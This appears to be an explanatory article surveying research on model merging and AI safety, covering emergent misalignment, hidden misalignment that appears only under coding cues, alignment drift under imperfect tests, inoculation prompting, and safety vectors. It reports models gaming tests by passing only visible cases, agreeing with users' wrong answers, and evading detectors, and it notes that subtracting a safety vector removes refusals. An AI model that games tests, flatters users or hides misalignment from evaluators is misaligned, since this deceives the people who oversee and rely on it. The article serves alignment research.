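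A small weight change can hold an important skill. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) compares the weight changes from imitating example answers with those from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The changes from imitation were about 30 times as large, and in a plain merge they could overwhelm the reasoning ability gained from reinforcement learning. A safety behaviour that also depends on small weight changes could be lost in the same way.

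Choudhary and colleagues also looked inside the models to find which of Gemma's 104 attention heads (the units that move information between words) each one needed. The plain average still relied on 43% of the heads that only the grading specialist needed and 82% of those that only the refusal specialist needed. The merge made with DARE and TIES relied on 60% of the grading heads and 29% of the refusal heads, yet it refused the most jailbreaks and could hardly grade. The share of a specialist's heads that a merge still uses is evidently a poor guide to whether it keeps that specialist's behaviour.

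### Emergent misalignment as a bundle of traits

In the 2025 experiment that uncovered emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model only to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

A narrow task and the broader misalignment learned with it seem hard to separate by ordinary changes to training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset to find a run that learned the task just as well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example. They also measured how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity, and the change on training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with the change on unrelated test prompts. One internal change may therefore produce much of both behaviours, which would be closer to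 pleiotropy than to linkage.

Merging offers another way to test whether the narrow and broad behaviours are a single trait. It scales the whole weight change by one factor, so if they are, they should weaken together.

### What the other model already has

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, ran this test on four LoRA adapters that other researchers had released for studying emergent misalignment. Two of the adapters had learned bad medical advice and two had learned risky financial advice, one of each for Qwen2.5-14B and for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhou and Rodolà merged each specialist with a partner adapter for the same model. They use λ for the partner's share, so their 0.4 is 0.6 in the convention used here, where λ is the misaligned specialist's share:

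ΔW_merged = λΔW_specialist + (1 − λ)ΔW_partner

In the main experiments, they first scaled each matrix in the partner's change to the size of the corresponding matrix in the specialist's. This avoids the imbalance in the Gemma merges. A judge model then scored the answers to eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly, and to eight matching questions from the specialist's field.

In the first pairs tested, both adapters were misaligned, one by medical data and the other by financial data. The table shows how much broad misalignment survived the merge. For these pairs, 100% is the weighted average of the two specialists' misalignment rates. When the medical specialist is merged with a harmless partner, 100% is the medical specialist's own rate.

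| Specialist's share (λ) | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

When a misaligned model was merged with another misaligned model, between 83% and 96% of the broad misalignment remained at every mixing ratio. An even mix with a harmless model removed nearly all of it. A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose fine-tuning changes three weights by (1, 0, 1) in a misaligned medical specialist and by (0, 1, 1) in a misaligned financial specialist, and the change to the third weight produces the broad misalignment. Averaging the two gives (0.5, 0.5, 1), which halves each narrow change but leaves the shared one at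 full size.

An earlier experiment on a much smaller language model, BERT, fits this pattern. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) trained six models to classify film reviews and planted a different shortcut in each one's data, such as an inserted word that revealed the label. The average of all six models lost nearly every shortcut and classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the separate models. When two models had learned the same shortcut, the merged model mostly kept it.

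Zhou and Rodolà next tested merges for an ability that neither parent had. They used activation oracles, which are adapters trained to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. One oracle was trained to classify this activity, one to answer questions about hidden instructions, and one to do both. Each was asked to find a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task none of the oracles had been trained on. The jointly trained oracle succeeded on 23.7% of the prompts, neither single-task oracle succeeded on more than 9.5%, and merges of the two single-task oracles scored between 6.2% and 12.6%.

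To see why, Zhou and Rodolà looked for the mixture of the two single-task changes that came closest to the joint one:

min over α, β of ‖ΔW_joint − αΔW₁ − βΔW₂‖²

The best mixture captured only 37% of the joint change's squared length in Qwen3-8B and 30% in Gemma-2-9B. For example, if the single-task changes are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the joint change is (0.5, 0.5, 1), no choice of α and β can change the third weight, so the best mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which captures a third of the squared length. In Qwen3-8B, adding only the missing part to the model had no effect, but adding it gradually to the best mixture raised the success rate almost linearly, from 9.7% to the joint oracle's 23.7%.

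The low capture figures probably overstate the obstacle, because some of the missing 63% may be ordinary variation between training runs, which end at somewhat different weights even on the same data. But every merge that Zhou and Rodolà tried fell well short of the joint oracle, so the failure doesn't depend on the geometry. Merging might also fail to produce safety behaviours that need two kinds of training at once. For example, noticing that a routine dose is dangerous for a particular patient takes both medical knowledge and caution.

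### The warning sign can fade before the harm

The third result matters most for safety testing. When only the specialist was misaligned, its broad misalignment faded faster than the narrow harmful behaviour it had been trained on. In the medical Qwen merge with a 60% specialist share, 10% of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37% of the bad medical advice. Across four specialists and seven mixing weights, the gap was significant in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly reversed in none. The comparisons aren't independent, since each specialist appears seven times, but their consistency is still impressive.

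The gap also persisted when Zhou and Rodolà tried two more partners on the Llama models, one trained on maths and one on retrieval, and when they varied the judge's cut-offs for a misaligned answer. No comparison reversed significantly. They also shrank the specialist's change without adding a partner, which is the same as blending the specialist with its aligned parent, and the result was in the same direction. The gap remained with another merging method too. At a 70% share in Qwen, TIES kept 8% of the broad misalignment and 30% of the narrow harm, compared with 34% and 50% for the plain merge.

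Zhou and Rodolà think the narrow behaviour the models were trained on is stored more redundantly than the broad misalignment. They kept random subsets of each adapter's entries, without merging, and the narrow behaviour survived better in all 30 cases. With 60% of the entries left, the models still had about 20% to 30% of the narrow behaviour but never more than about 10% of the broad misalignment. Keeping only the largest quarter of the entries in Qwen preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow harm, so the small weight changes mattered little.

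The same pattern could arise if some behaviours are more strongly favoured than others, as in the earlier example with "Sorry" and "Sure". If the specialist is much more likely to give harmful answers than good ones on medical questions, but only slightly more likely on general questions, blending can restore good general answers while the medical advice remains harmful.

Testers who ask only general questions can miss harmful behaviour that survives a merge. Suppose a specialist model gives misaligned answers to 20% of general questions and harmful answers to 50% of medical ones. At the survival rates from the medical Qwen merge, the merged model would give misaligned answers to 2% of general questions and harmful answers to 18.5% of medical ones. A tester who reads 50 general answers has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Fifty medical answers would almost certainly reveal the problem,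 but the tester has to know to check medicine.

Other repairs can hide misalignment in a similar way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. The models gave misaligned answers to the standard general questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations also passed the standard test but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained coding cues.

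Dubiński and colleagues mixed data rather than weights, so it is an inference that merged models also have misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains certain cues. The narrow harm that Zhou and Rodolà found could be a mild form of this effect, since questions from the specialist's own field resemble its training data. In both cases, a developer should test a merged model with prompts that resemble the training data of every model that went into it, because broad questions alone can miss the remaining harmful behaviour.

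A merge can also remove both harms. When Zhou and Rodolà merged the Llama specialists with the retrieval adapter at its natural size, a 10% share for that adapter was enough to eliminate both the broad misalignment and the narrow harm. They describe this adapter as strongly aligning, and other adapters may not work as well. The maths adapter, at its natural size, left the usual gap between the two harms.

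### Do good traits fade in the same way?

Averaging affects useful and harmful traits alike, so a good trait that only one model has should be at risk too. A model fine-tuned for medicine might have learned that a certain drug combination is dangerous, or that a question about insulin calls for a warning. If the aligned parent lacks this judgement, blending the two models dilutes it. A general habit of refusing bomb-making requests, which both models probably still have to some degree, should survive better. This is an inference from the experiments on misalignment and shortcuts.

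It is less clear whether such judgement would fade faster than the medical skill. If caution was a by-product of medical training, the misalignment results suggest it would fade first. The best merge of activation oracles kept 84% of the joint oracle's trained classification ability but only 53% of its ability to find secret words, which was a useful by-product of training. If developers had trained the caution directly, with many examples, it might last as long as any other skill.

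In the Gemma merges, the broad behaviour (refusal) survived and the finer one (grading) was lost, but the misaligned adapters lost the broad behaviour first, so breadth alone doesn't determine what survives. It seems more likely that direct training and a strong weight change help a behaviour last. Refusal was trained on 262,000 examples, while broad misalignment had no training examples of its own. However, the two experiments used different models and measures, so they can't establish this as a rule.

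Harm classification can survive a transfer between models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Guard Vector*, took the weight difference that turns an ordinary language model into a guard model, which classifies text as safe or harmful, and added it to another model, where the classification still worked. The result probably differed from the Gemma experiment because no other trained behaviour competed with the classification to determine the reply, whereas the refusal specialist had learned to answer the same kind of prompt with a refusal.

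Safety results for real medical merges are mixed. *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's MediPhi models, which merge Phi-3.5-mini with medical specialist models at shares of only 10% to 25%. A judge scored the harmfulness of answers to questions a doctor might ask from 1 to 5, with 1 for a strict refusal and violations starting at 3. The original Phi-3.5 scored 1.46, and most of the merges scored close to that. The merge specialised in medical coding scored 1.90. A version given further clinical training after merging scored 1.99 and complied with 12.1 percentage points more jailbreaks than Phi-3.5.

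The merges kept most of the parent's safety, as expected with such low shares. Corbeil and colleagues compared them with Phi-3.5 and not with the specialists before merging, so the results can't show whether any of the specialists' safety judgement survived.

Their results do show that a model can become safer on some questions within a field and less safe on others. Med42, a medical version of Llama 3, was less harmful than Llama 3 on questions from patients (about 2.0 compared with 2.2) but more harmful on questions from clinicians (1.82 compared with 1.57). Part of the improvement on patient questions was in areas that depend on medical knowledge, such as misinformation and overconfident diagnosis. A developer who merges such a model with its parent to restore refusals might lose some of that improvement, and a general refusal test wouldn't detect the loss.

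### Gradual and abrupt changes

As the mixing weight changes, some behaviours also change gradually and others abruptly. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) merged two DeepSeek models with 671 billion parameters each: V3-0324, which answers directly, and R1, which first writes out a long chain of reasoning. All the merges worked, and the average score on a maths competition and a conversation test rose gradually as R1's share grew. R1 also puts a special marker between its reasoning and its final answer, which V3-0324 doesn't do. This behaviour appeared abruptly in the merges, which usually produced the marker when R1's share was 0.504 or more and generally didn't when it was lower.

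Klagges and colleagues also found that they could separate some traits by choosing which parts to take from each model. Both models, R1 and V3-0324, contain many small subnetworks called routed experts, only a few of which are active for each word. TNG, the company behind the work, released a merge called R1T Chimera that has R1's routed experts and V3-0324's weights everywhere else. It performed about as well as R1 while writing about 40% less. The paper reports no safety tests, so it does not show whether refusals survived the merge.

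Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw the same kind of jump in a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, when they blended a version that answers directly with one that reasons first (*Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*). The table gives results for a maths competition and for IFEval, the test of following explicit instructions.

| Share of the reasoning model | Maths answers with explicit reasoning | Maths accuracy | Instructions followed |
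|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.6% | 83.5% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 52.2% | 79.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 55.8% | 70.2% |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 71.0% | 85.9% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 80.5% | 86.9% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 80.4% | 86.6% |

Between shares of 0.4 and 0.6, the merged models went from almost never reasoning explicitly to always doing so, while their maths accuracy climbed fairly steadily. In Qwen3-30B the jump came at higher shares, between 0.5 and 0.8, so the 50% threshold in the DeepSeek merges isn't a general rule. Instruction following, which both original models did well, fell by about 15 points near the middle and then recovered. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the drop to blends that didn't yet separate their reasoning from their answer, and so wrote too much and exceeded length limits.

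A simple explanation for the difference in speed is that ability scores average over many problems. If one problem becomes solvable at λ = 0.2, another at 0.4, and so on, accuracy rises in small steps. The choice to use a reasoning format is nearly the same on every prompt, so it changes for all of them at once. Refusals might fall in between, because they begin with a similar choice of opening words, but the probability of refusing varies between requests.

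If refusals can jump like this, a safety test at λ = 0.4 is a poor guide to how a merge at 0.5 will behave, and developers need to test the exact blend they intend to release. Abrupt changes could also affect how the Gemma results should be interpreted, because Choudhary and colleagues tested only equal shares, and a habit of answering with a grade is much like a reasoning format. Someone who tested Qwen3-4B only at a share of 0.4 might have concluded that merging destroys explicit reasoning, but a slightly larger share restores it completely. A somewhat larger share for the grading specialist might likewise restore the grades, though it might also reduce refusals by an unknown amount.

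## Can testing many merges, or training differently, keep both?

Nobody can yet reliably predict how a merge will behave, but making one takes little compute, so a developer can make many, test them all and keep the best. Developers can also change the training so that the specialist model loses less safety to begin with, or so that its changes are easier to separate afterwards.

### Searching over mixing weights

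A search needs a merging recipe with at least one adjustable number, such as λ, and at least two scores for each candidate. The scores below are invented, and the best possible score is 1.

| Merge | Skill | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The developer can discard merge C, because B is better on both scores. No other merge beats A, B or D on both, so these three form the Pareto front. The choice among them depends on how much skill the developer would give up for safety. Someone who requires a safety score of at least 0.75 would choose B. Over-refusal should be a third score, because otherwise a merge that refuses everything would always be on the front.

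Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues made safety part of such a search in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024). They found that ordinary merging methods passed on misalignment along with expertise. Some methods choose their mixing weights by testing candidates on example data, which usually covers only the skills. Hammoud and colleagues generated safety examples and added them to this data, so the search selected for safety as well as skill. The resulting merges did well both in their fields and on safety.

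Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With one mixing weight, 20 values cover the whole line between two models. With a separate weight for each of four blocks of layers, ten values per block already make 10,000 merges. Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, let the results so far decide which merge to test next:

1. Test a few starting merges and the original models.
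2. Fit a statistical model to each score. It predicts the score at untested mixing weights and gives a margin of uncertainty.
3. Make and test the merge that should improve the front the most.
4. Update the predictions and repeat, 100 times in all.

They measured the quality of a front by its hypervolume, which for two scores is the total area its merges cover. Each merge covers the rectangle between a fixed, poor reference point and its scores. With the reference point at (0, 0), merges A, B and D together cover an area of 0.72. A new merge at (0.80, 0.70) would raise this to 0.74, while one at (0.60, 0.75) would add nothing because B's rectangle already covers it.

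Agarwal and colleagues merged versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B that specialised in following instructions and in maths, then added a third version for code. The search used 30% of each benchmark, and they retested the merges it selected on the other 70%. The table gives the gain in hypervolume over a random search, measured on that 70% and averaged over ten runs.

| Models merged | One weight per model | TIES | Separate weights for four blocks of layers |
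|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, two models | −1% | +15% | +9% |
| Qwen, three models | +2% | +27% | +12% |
| Llama, two models | +2% | +50% | +20% |
| Llama, three models | +17% | +680% | +119% |

The percentages depend on the reference point, so they don't show how much more accurate the merges were. The 680% mainly reflects how badly random settings of TIES did. The guided search also tested between 4 and 18 more merges per run than the random search. Still, it is clear enough that guided search helps a lot when there are many numbers to set and hardly at all when there is only a single mixing weight.

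A search can find a good merge only if the recipe can produce one. In one Qwen run, the search found merges that beat both original models on instruction following and maths. In a Llama run, no merge matched the better original on both scores, so the developer still had to trade one skill for the other.

None of these scores measured safety. Replacing one of them with the attack success rate would be simple, but the search might work less well because its statistical models usually assume that similar mixing weights give similar scores. Some behaviours change abruptly, as the reasoning format did in the DeepSeek and Qwen blends, and a few widely spaced tests could miss such a change.

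Most of the compute goes into testing. Scoring one merge on the 440 requests of SORRY-Bench, the 250 safe prompts of XSTest and 400 maths problems requires 1,090 answers, so scoring 100 merges requires 109,000. A judge model also has to read the answers to the first two sets. This takes far less compute than training a large model, but more than the negligible amount that repairing a model by merging seems to need at first.

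### What selection can miss

Choosing the best of many merges favours those that scored well by chance. Suppose 100 merges all answer 10% of harmful requests, and a developer tests each on 100 requests. Each merge has a 0.8% chance of answering three or fewer. If the results are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one of the 100 merges will do so, and the developer would then report an attack success rate of 3% or less for a merge whose true rate is 10%. In practice the effect is smaller, because similar merges tend to fail on the same requests and so their results aren't independent.

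The solution is to retest the winning merge on requests that the search didn't use. Agarwal and colleagues did this for skills, and guided search kept its advantage in 11 of 12 comparisons. This is good evidence that the gains from a careful search aren't just due to chance.

Testing merges on new requests of the same kind doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. In Zhou and Rodolà's merges, broad misalignment faded before the bad medical advice did, so a search that scored safety only on general questions would have accepted a merge that still gave much of that advice. Similarly, a search that scored only accuracy and calibration would have ranked Hu and colleagues' 10% Gemma blend above the aligned model, despite the blend's much worse ToxiGen score.

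*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, discusses a more general form of this worry. Under their alignment drift hypothesis, an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough successive changes if the tests are fixed and unreliable, even if developers select for alignment at every step. Selecting with these tests removes the faults they detect, so faults the tests miss make up a growing share of those that remain.

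Suppose a developer keeps a large pool of merges and makes new ones from them in every generation. Each merge without a safety fault has a 10% chance of acquiring one per generation. The tests catch 80% of new faults, and the developer replaces the rejected merges with copies of those that passed. The other 20% of faults are of a kind the tests never detect.

| Generations | Faulty merges without testing | Faulty merges with testing |
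|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 65% | 27% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |

Testing helps at every stage, but after 20 generations more than half of the merges in the pool are faulty, even though all of them passed every test. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on faults being permanent and equally likely in every merge.

Clymer and colleagues dropped the second of these assumptions in a simulation of 10,000 AI agents. Each agent had its own chance of becoming misaligned, and its misalignment was either detectable or not. Agents that drifted quickly were more likely to be caught, so the population came to consist of slow drifters. Alignment then fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But when the starting population contained few slow drifters, much more undetectable misalignment built up before the decline slowed.

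In their second model, training by gradient descent also weakened the detector. Each time the detector reported a problem, the training step slightly improved the model's alignment but also made the detector slightly less likely to report problems. A search over a few mixing weights has much less room to defeat a test than training that adjusts billions of weights. This favours searching with simple recipes, although Agarwal and colleagues found that richer recipes gave better trade-offs.

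The hypothesis also faces a good theoretical objection. Aligned models may be so rare among possible models that random changes tend to make them misaligned, but models that are misaligned and still pass every test are rare too. Rarity alone therefore doesn't explain why an aligned model would drift into hidden misalignment. One possible explanation is that far more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment, but Clymer and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested this.

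The evidence for drift is mixed. In support, they cite Qi and colleagues' finding that harmless fine-tuning erodes refusals, and a study in which training against lie detectors made the detectors less effective. Against it, they cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose written reasoning appears mostly benign even though its developers didn't train it to be honest or harmless. They conclude that the drift hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents but might describe more capable ones better.

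A single search over merges of two fixed models carries little of this risk because it involves only one round of selection. The worry applies more to public model hubs, where developers merge models that are already merges and often select them on the same few benchmarks. Selection prevented visible damage in Gilestro's six-generation experiment, but the experiment didn't measure hidden faults.

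### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

A developer who controls the fine-tuning can try to stop the specialist from learning the unwanted trait. One method, inoculation prompting, is to ask for the trait during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied training data that taught a skill and a bad habit together, such as programs that pass the one test shown in the prompt but fail on other inputs. They left the programs unchanged and added an instruction to each training prompt, for example a request for code that works only on the given test. They left this instruction out of the prompts when using the trained model.

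An invented example shows why this might work. Let b be the model's tendency to cheat on an ordinary prompt, and let c be the amount the added instruction contributes to that tendency. The chance of cheating is 1/(1 + e^(−b)) without the instruction and 1/(1 + e^(−(b + c))) with it. Before training, b is −4, so the model almost never cheats. All the training data shows cheating, which raises the total tendency on the training prompts to 4. If b and c both apply, they share the increase equally.

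| Instruction during training | c before training | b after training | Chance of cheating in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 | 98% |
| Unrelated to cheating | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Weak request to cheat | 1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Strong request to cheat | 7 | −3.5 | 3% |

If the training prompts strongly request cheating, the model cheats on them even before training, so training does little to change that behavior. The model can still learn the other things the examples teach, such as correct syntax.

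The experiments agree with two predictions of this simple model. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write any code in C#, worked much worse than requests for the bad behaviour. Instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training also protected better against it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. The fifth case used a model without instruction training, which didn't cheat when asked, so this way of choosing an instruction failed. Some inoculation prompts still worked well on it, which the simple model doesn't explain.

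| Model | Skill taught | Bad habit that ordinary training produced | Effect of inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | Solving Python problems | Passing only the visible test | More correct solutions and less cheating |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Rating restaurant reviews | Rating reviews higher if they mention ambiance | The best instruction restored most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma-2B-Instruct | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with the user's wrong answers | Usually less agreement, with a small loss of accuracy |
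| Qwen-2-7B | Writing persuasive replies | Harassment | Less harassment with four of five instructions, and slightly more persuasive replies |

In the Python experiment, with two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems after training than before, even though every training example was a cheat. So inoculation can separate a skill from a bad habit even when the same examples teach both. When the training data was clean, inoculation didn't significantly harm the skills, although one model became worse at following instructions.

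The method is sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced Gemma's tendency to agree with wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. A developer therefore has to test several instructions and select one, which brings back the problems of selection.

The misaligned behaviour can also return under other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant, and repeated the training with eight random seeds. Earlier work had found that this prompt reduced emergent misalignment on the standard test, but the models still gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including a benign one. In the invented model, training raises c as well as b, so anything in a later prompt that resembles the instruction could bring out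 the behaviour.

It isn't obvious how to apply inoculation to the loss of refusals. In three of Wichers and colleagues' four experiments, the training examples showed the unwanted behaviour, so the instruction could name it. The Gemma experiment is a closer parallel, because the user's answers were always correct in training and agreement with wrong answers developed as a side effect. Even there, every example showed the model agreeing with the user, so an instruction could address that, for example by saying that the user was right. Ordinary maths or medical data shows no related behaviour for an instruction to name, yet training on it can still weaken refusals. An instruction to comply with every request might prevent some of that loss, but this is speculation. An inoculated specialist should be easier to merge, because there is less harm to remove, but Wichers and colleagues did not test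 merging.

### Building a cleaner safety vector

The developer can also train extra models only to find out which weight changes belong to safety. RESTA did this with one deliberately harmful copy of the aligned parent. Training two copies in opposite directions could give a cleaner result. Both copies see the same requests, but one learns to refuse them and the other to comply. Each copy's change then has a part that is specific to its behaviour, s or −s, and a part c that both share, such as adapting to the subject and length of the examples:

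τ_refuse = c + s

τ_comply = c − s

Subtracting τ_comply from τ_refuse and halving the result gives s. For example, if τ_refuse is (0.3, 0.5) and τ_comply is (0.3, −0.3), then s is (0, 0.4). A safety vector made from the complying copy alone, as in RESTA, would be −τ_comply, or (−0.3, 0.3). Adding it to a specialist would also change the first weight, which is unrelated to refusing, and could damage the skill.

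In real training, the two copies follow different paths, so their shared changes don't cancel exactly, and s may contain over-refusal as well as safety. SafePatching, which also trained two copies in opposite directions, had to filter the resulting patches to separate safety from over-refusal. The size of the correction also matters. Song and Zheng report that aggressively subtracting a task vector to remove bias often harms fluency and task performance, while cautious merging may leave too much of the problem in place. They also note that anyone who has the safety vector can subtract it from an aligned model to remove its safety.

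### Confining a trait to chosen weights

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024 as a way to choose in advance where a model will store what it learns from particular data. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. To use gradient routing, the developer labels some of the data and reserves a group of weights for it. When the model trains on a labelled example, a mask blocks changes to all other weights. The developer can later delete the reserved weights, which ideally removes what the model learned from the labelled data without affecting the rest.

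In the earlier two-weight model, skill was x − y and harm was −y, so training on the task used both weights. Before any merge, gradient routing would reserve y for harmful examples and block it during task training, forcing the model to learn the skill through x alone. Deleting the change to y would then not reduce the skill.

Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to remove chosen knowledge from small language models, even when they had labelled only part of the relevant data. The rest of the model usually became somewhat worse. Later work on the method, such as *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), also concentrated on removing dangerous knowledge during pre-training. Keeping refusals intact is a different problem because a model may need to refuse requests in any field, so a developer can't confine refusals to weights that the other skills never use. Developers also have to apply gradient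 routing during training, so it can't repair a specialist that someone else has already released.

Teaching a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained refusals through a low-rank (LoRA) adapter instead of changing all the weights. The models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning and kept their reasoning ability in maths, science and code.

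A possible reason is that a LoRA adapter responds to only a few directions in its input. It changes a weight matrix by BA, so for an input x the output changes by B(Ax), which is zero whenever Ax is zero. For a rank-16 adapter on a matrix with 4,096 inputs, Ax depends on at most 16 independent directions, and the part of x in the remaining directions has no effect. On average, a random input has only 16/4,096, or 0.4%, of its squared length in those 16 directions. If harmful requests share a few directions that rarely appear in maths problems, the adapter can change the answers to harmful requests while barely affecting the answers to maths problems.

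Low rank doesn't guarantee this, since LoRA training on harmless instructions badly weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments. A few directions are evidently enough to weaken refusals as well as to teach them. The order of training may therefore matter. If the developer adds safety last, through a small adapter, no task training follows that could erode it, but this requires refusal data and the ability to train the specialist.

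### Mixing the data instead of the weights

The standard alternative to merging is to train one model on all the data, including safety examples. Data for one behaviour can then correct damage from data for another during training. But while merging requires only the finished models, this approach requires the developer to have all the data, choose the proportions and train again whenever the data or proportions change.

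*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) compared mixing training data with merging models across six languages, using models trained on different kinds of safety data. Merging improved safety by up to 10% and general performance by up to 8%. Merging models that had each been trained in a single language improved safety by about 7% and general performance by about 4%. Some merging algorithms didn't give consistent gains.

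In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, a separate paper with the same main title, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison. They used ten datasets of preferred and rejected answers, covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For merging, they divided the datasets into five groups, trained a model on each and combined the five models. For data mixing, they trained one model on the combined data, using three ways of choosing the examples or proportions. Both methods started from the same two aligned models.

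| Model | Helpfulness | Answers without hallucination | Safe answers | Score for not over-refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 |
| Best data mixture | 60.35 | 55.60 | 92.10 | 50.11 |
| Plain average of five models | 59.63 | 57.78 | 91.72 | 41.48 |
| RESM merge | 59.62 | 58.20 | 89.92 | 69.27 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 41.70 | 62.17 | 78.07 | 74.68 |
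| Best data mixture | 42.50 | 62.05 | 81.85 | 75.28 |
| Plain average of five models | 42.35 | 60.60 | 81.51 | 72.90 |
| RESM merge | 43.15 | 61.50 | 84.25 | 80.25 |

RESM, Yang and colleagues' own merging method, combines the main directions of each model's weight change and adjusts their strength layer by layer. It improved Llama by 15.0% on their overall measure, compared with 10.2% for the best data mixture. That measure averages the relative gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and harmlessness is the average of the last two columns.

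Almost all of the merge's advantage on Llama comes from the last column. The merge was much less prone to refusing harmless prompts, which is an improvement, but it gave more unsafe answers (10.1%) than the original model (8.8%) or the data mixture (7.9%). If harmlessness counted only safe answers, the overall gains would be nearly equal, at 2.9% for the merge and 2.5% for the mixture. A search that maximised the combined score would have allowed the extra unsafe answers.

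The Mistral results are better evidence for merging, because RESM improved safety and reduced over-refusal more than the best data mixture did. But plain averaging did slightly worse than the best mixture on every measure, so whether merging beats data mixing here depends on the merging method.

The experiment also doesn't show that merging reduces training, because Yang and colleagues had to train five models before they could merge them. Merging reduces training when the models already exist, or when the developer wants to change the balance later without retraining. Yang and colleagues also didn't repair a specialist model that had stopped refusing harmful requests. The closest comparison for that is Thakkar and colleagues' medical experiment, in which merging worked better than direct safety training.

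### Merging, distillation and separate specialists compared

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared more of the alternatives on one model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it in four stages, on maths, web search, online retail tasks and following instructions. The later stages overwrote much of what the earlier ones had taught. For example, accuracy on a maths competition fell from 25.8% after the first stage to 10.2% after the last. The researchers then tried several ways to recover the lost skills.

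| Method | Maths | Search | Retail | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialist for each task | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 | 48.8 |
| Training in stages | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 | 39.5 |
| Merging the four stages | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 | 35.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Distillation from the four stages | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 | 44.7 |
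| Adapters with routing | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 | 47.2 |

Merging recovered some maths and search skill but lost most of the retail skill, and it had the lowest average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to merging, because Wang and colleagues averaged the four models equally without searching for better mixing weights. They also merged successive stages of one model, in which some skills had already faded, rather than the four separate specialists. A search would probably have found a better merge, though perhaps not one that matched the last two methods.

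Supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' answers is a form of data mixing. Wang and colleagues had each specialist solve its own tasks, kept the good solutions and trained the final model on the combined set. This restored maths and search skills well but cut the score for following instructions from 84.8 to 53.6. Supervised fine-tuning generally changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning or distillation did, which may be why it overwrote more.

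In distillation, the final model generates its own answers, and the specialist for that task acts as its teacher, scoring each word by how likely the specialist would have been to generate it. Training then moves the final model towards its teacher. The corrections can be small because they apply to the model's own output. The method requires a further round of training with every teacher loaded. Wang and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 combined specialists mainly this way, so at least one leading laboratory prefers it to averaging weights.

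Routing came closest to matching the separate specialists. The model was first trained on all four tasks together, then was given a LoRA adapter for each task and a router to choose among them. This agrees with Gilestro's finding that routing beats averaging on hard tasks. The adapters are small, so they add little storage. Keeping four separate specialists with 8 billion parameters each would take about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with 16 gigabytes for a single merged model.

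Wang and colleagues report no safety scores in their main results, and the training process they describe leaves safety to a final alignment stage before release. Their ranking may therefore not hold for refusals. A method that perfectly preserves what each specialist model learned would also preserve any harmful behavior it learned.

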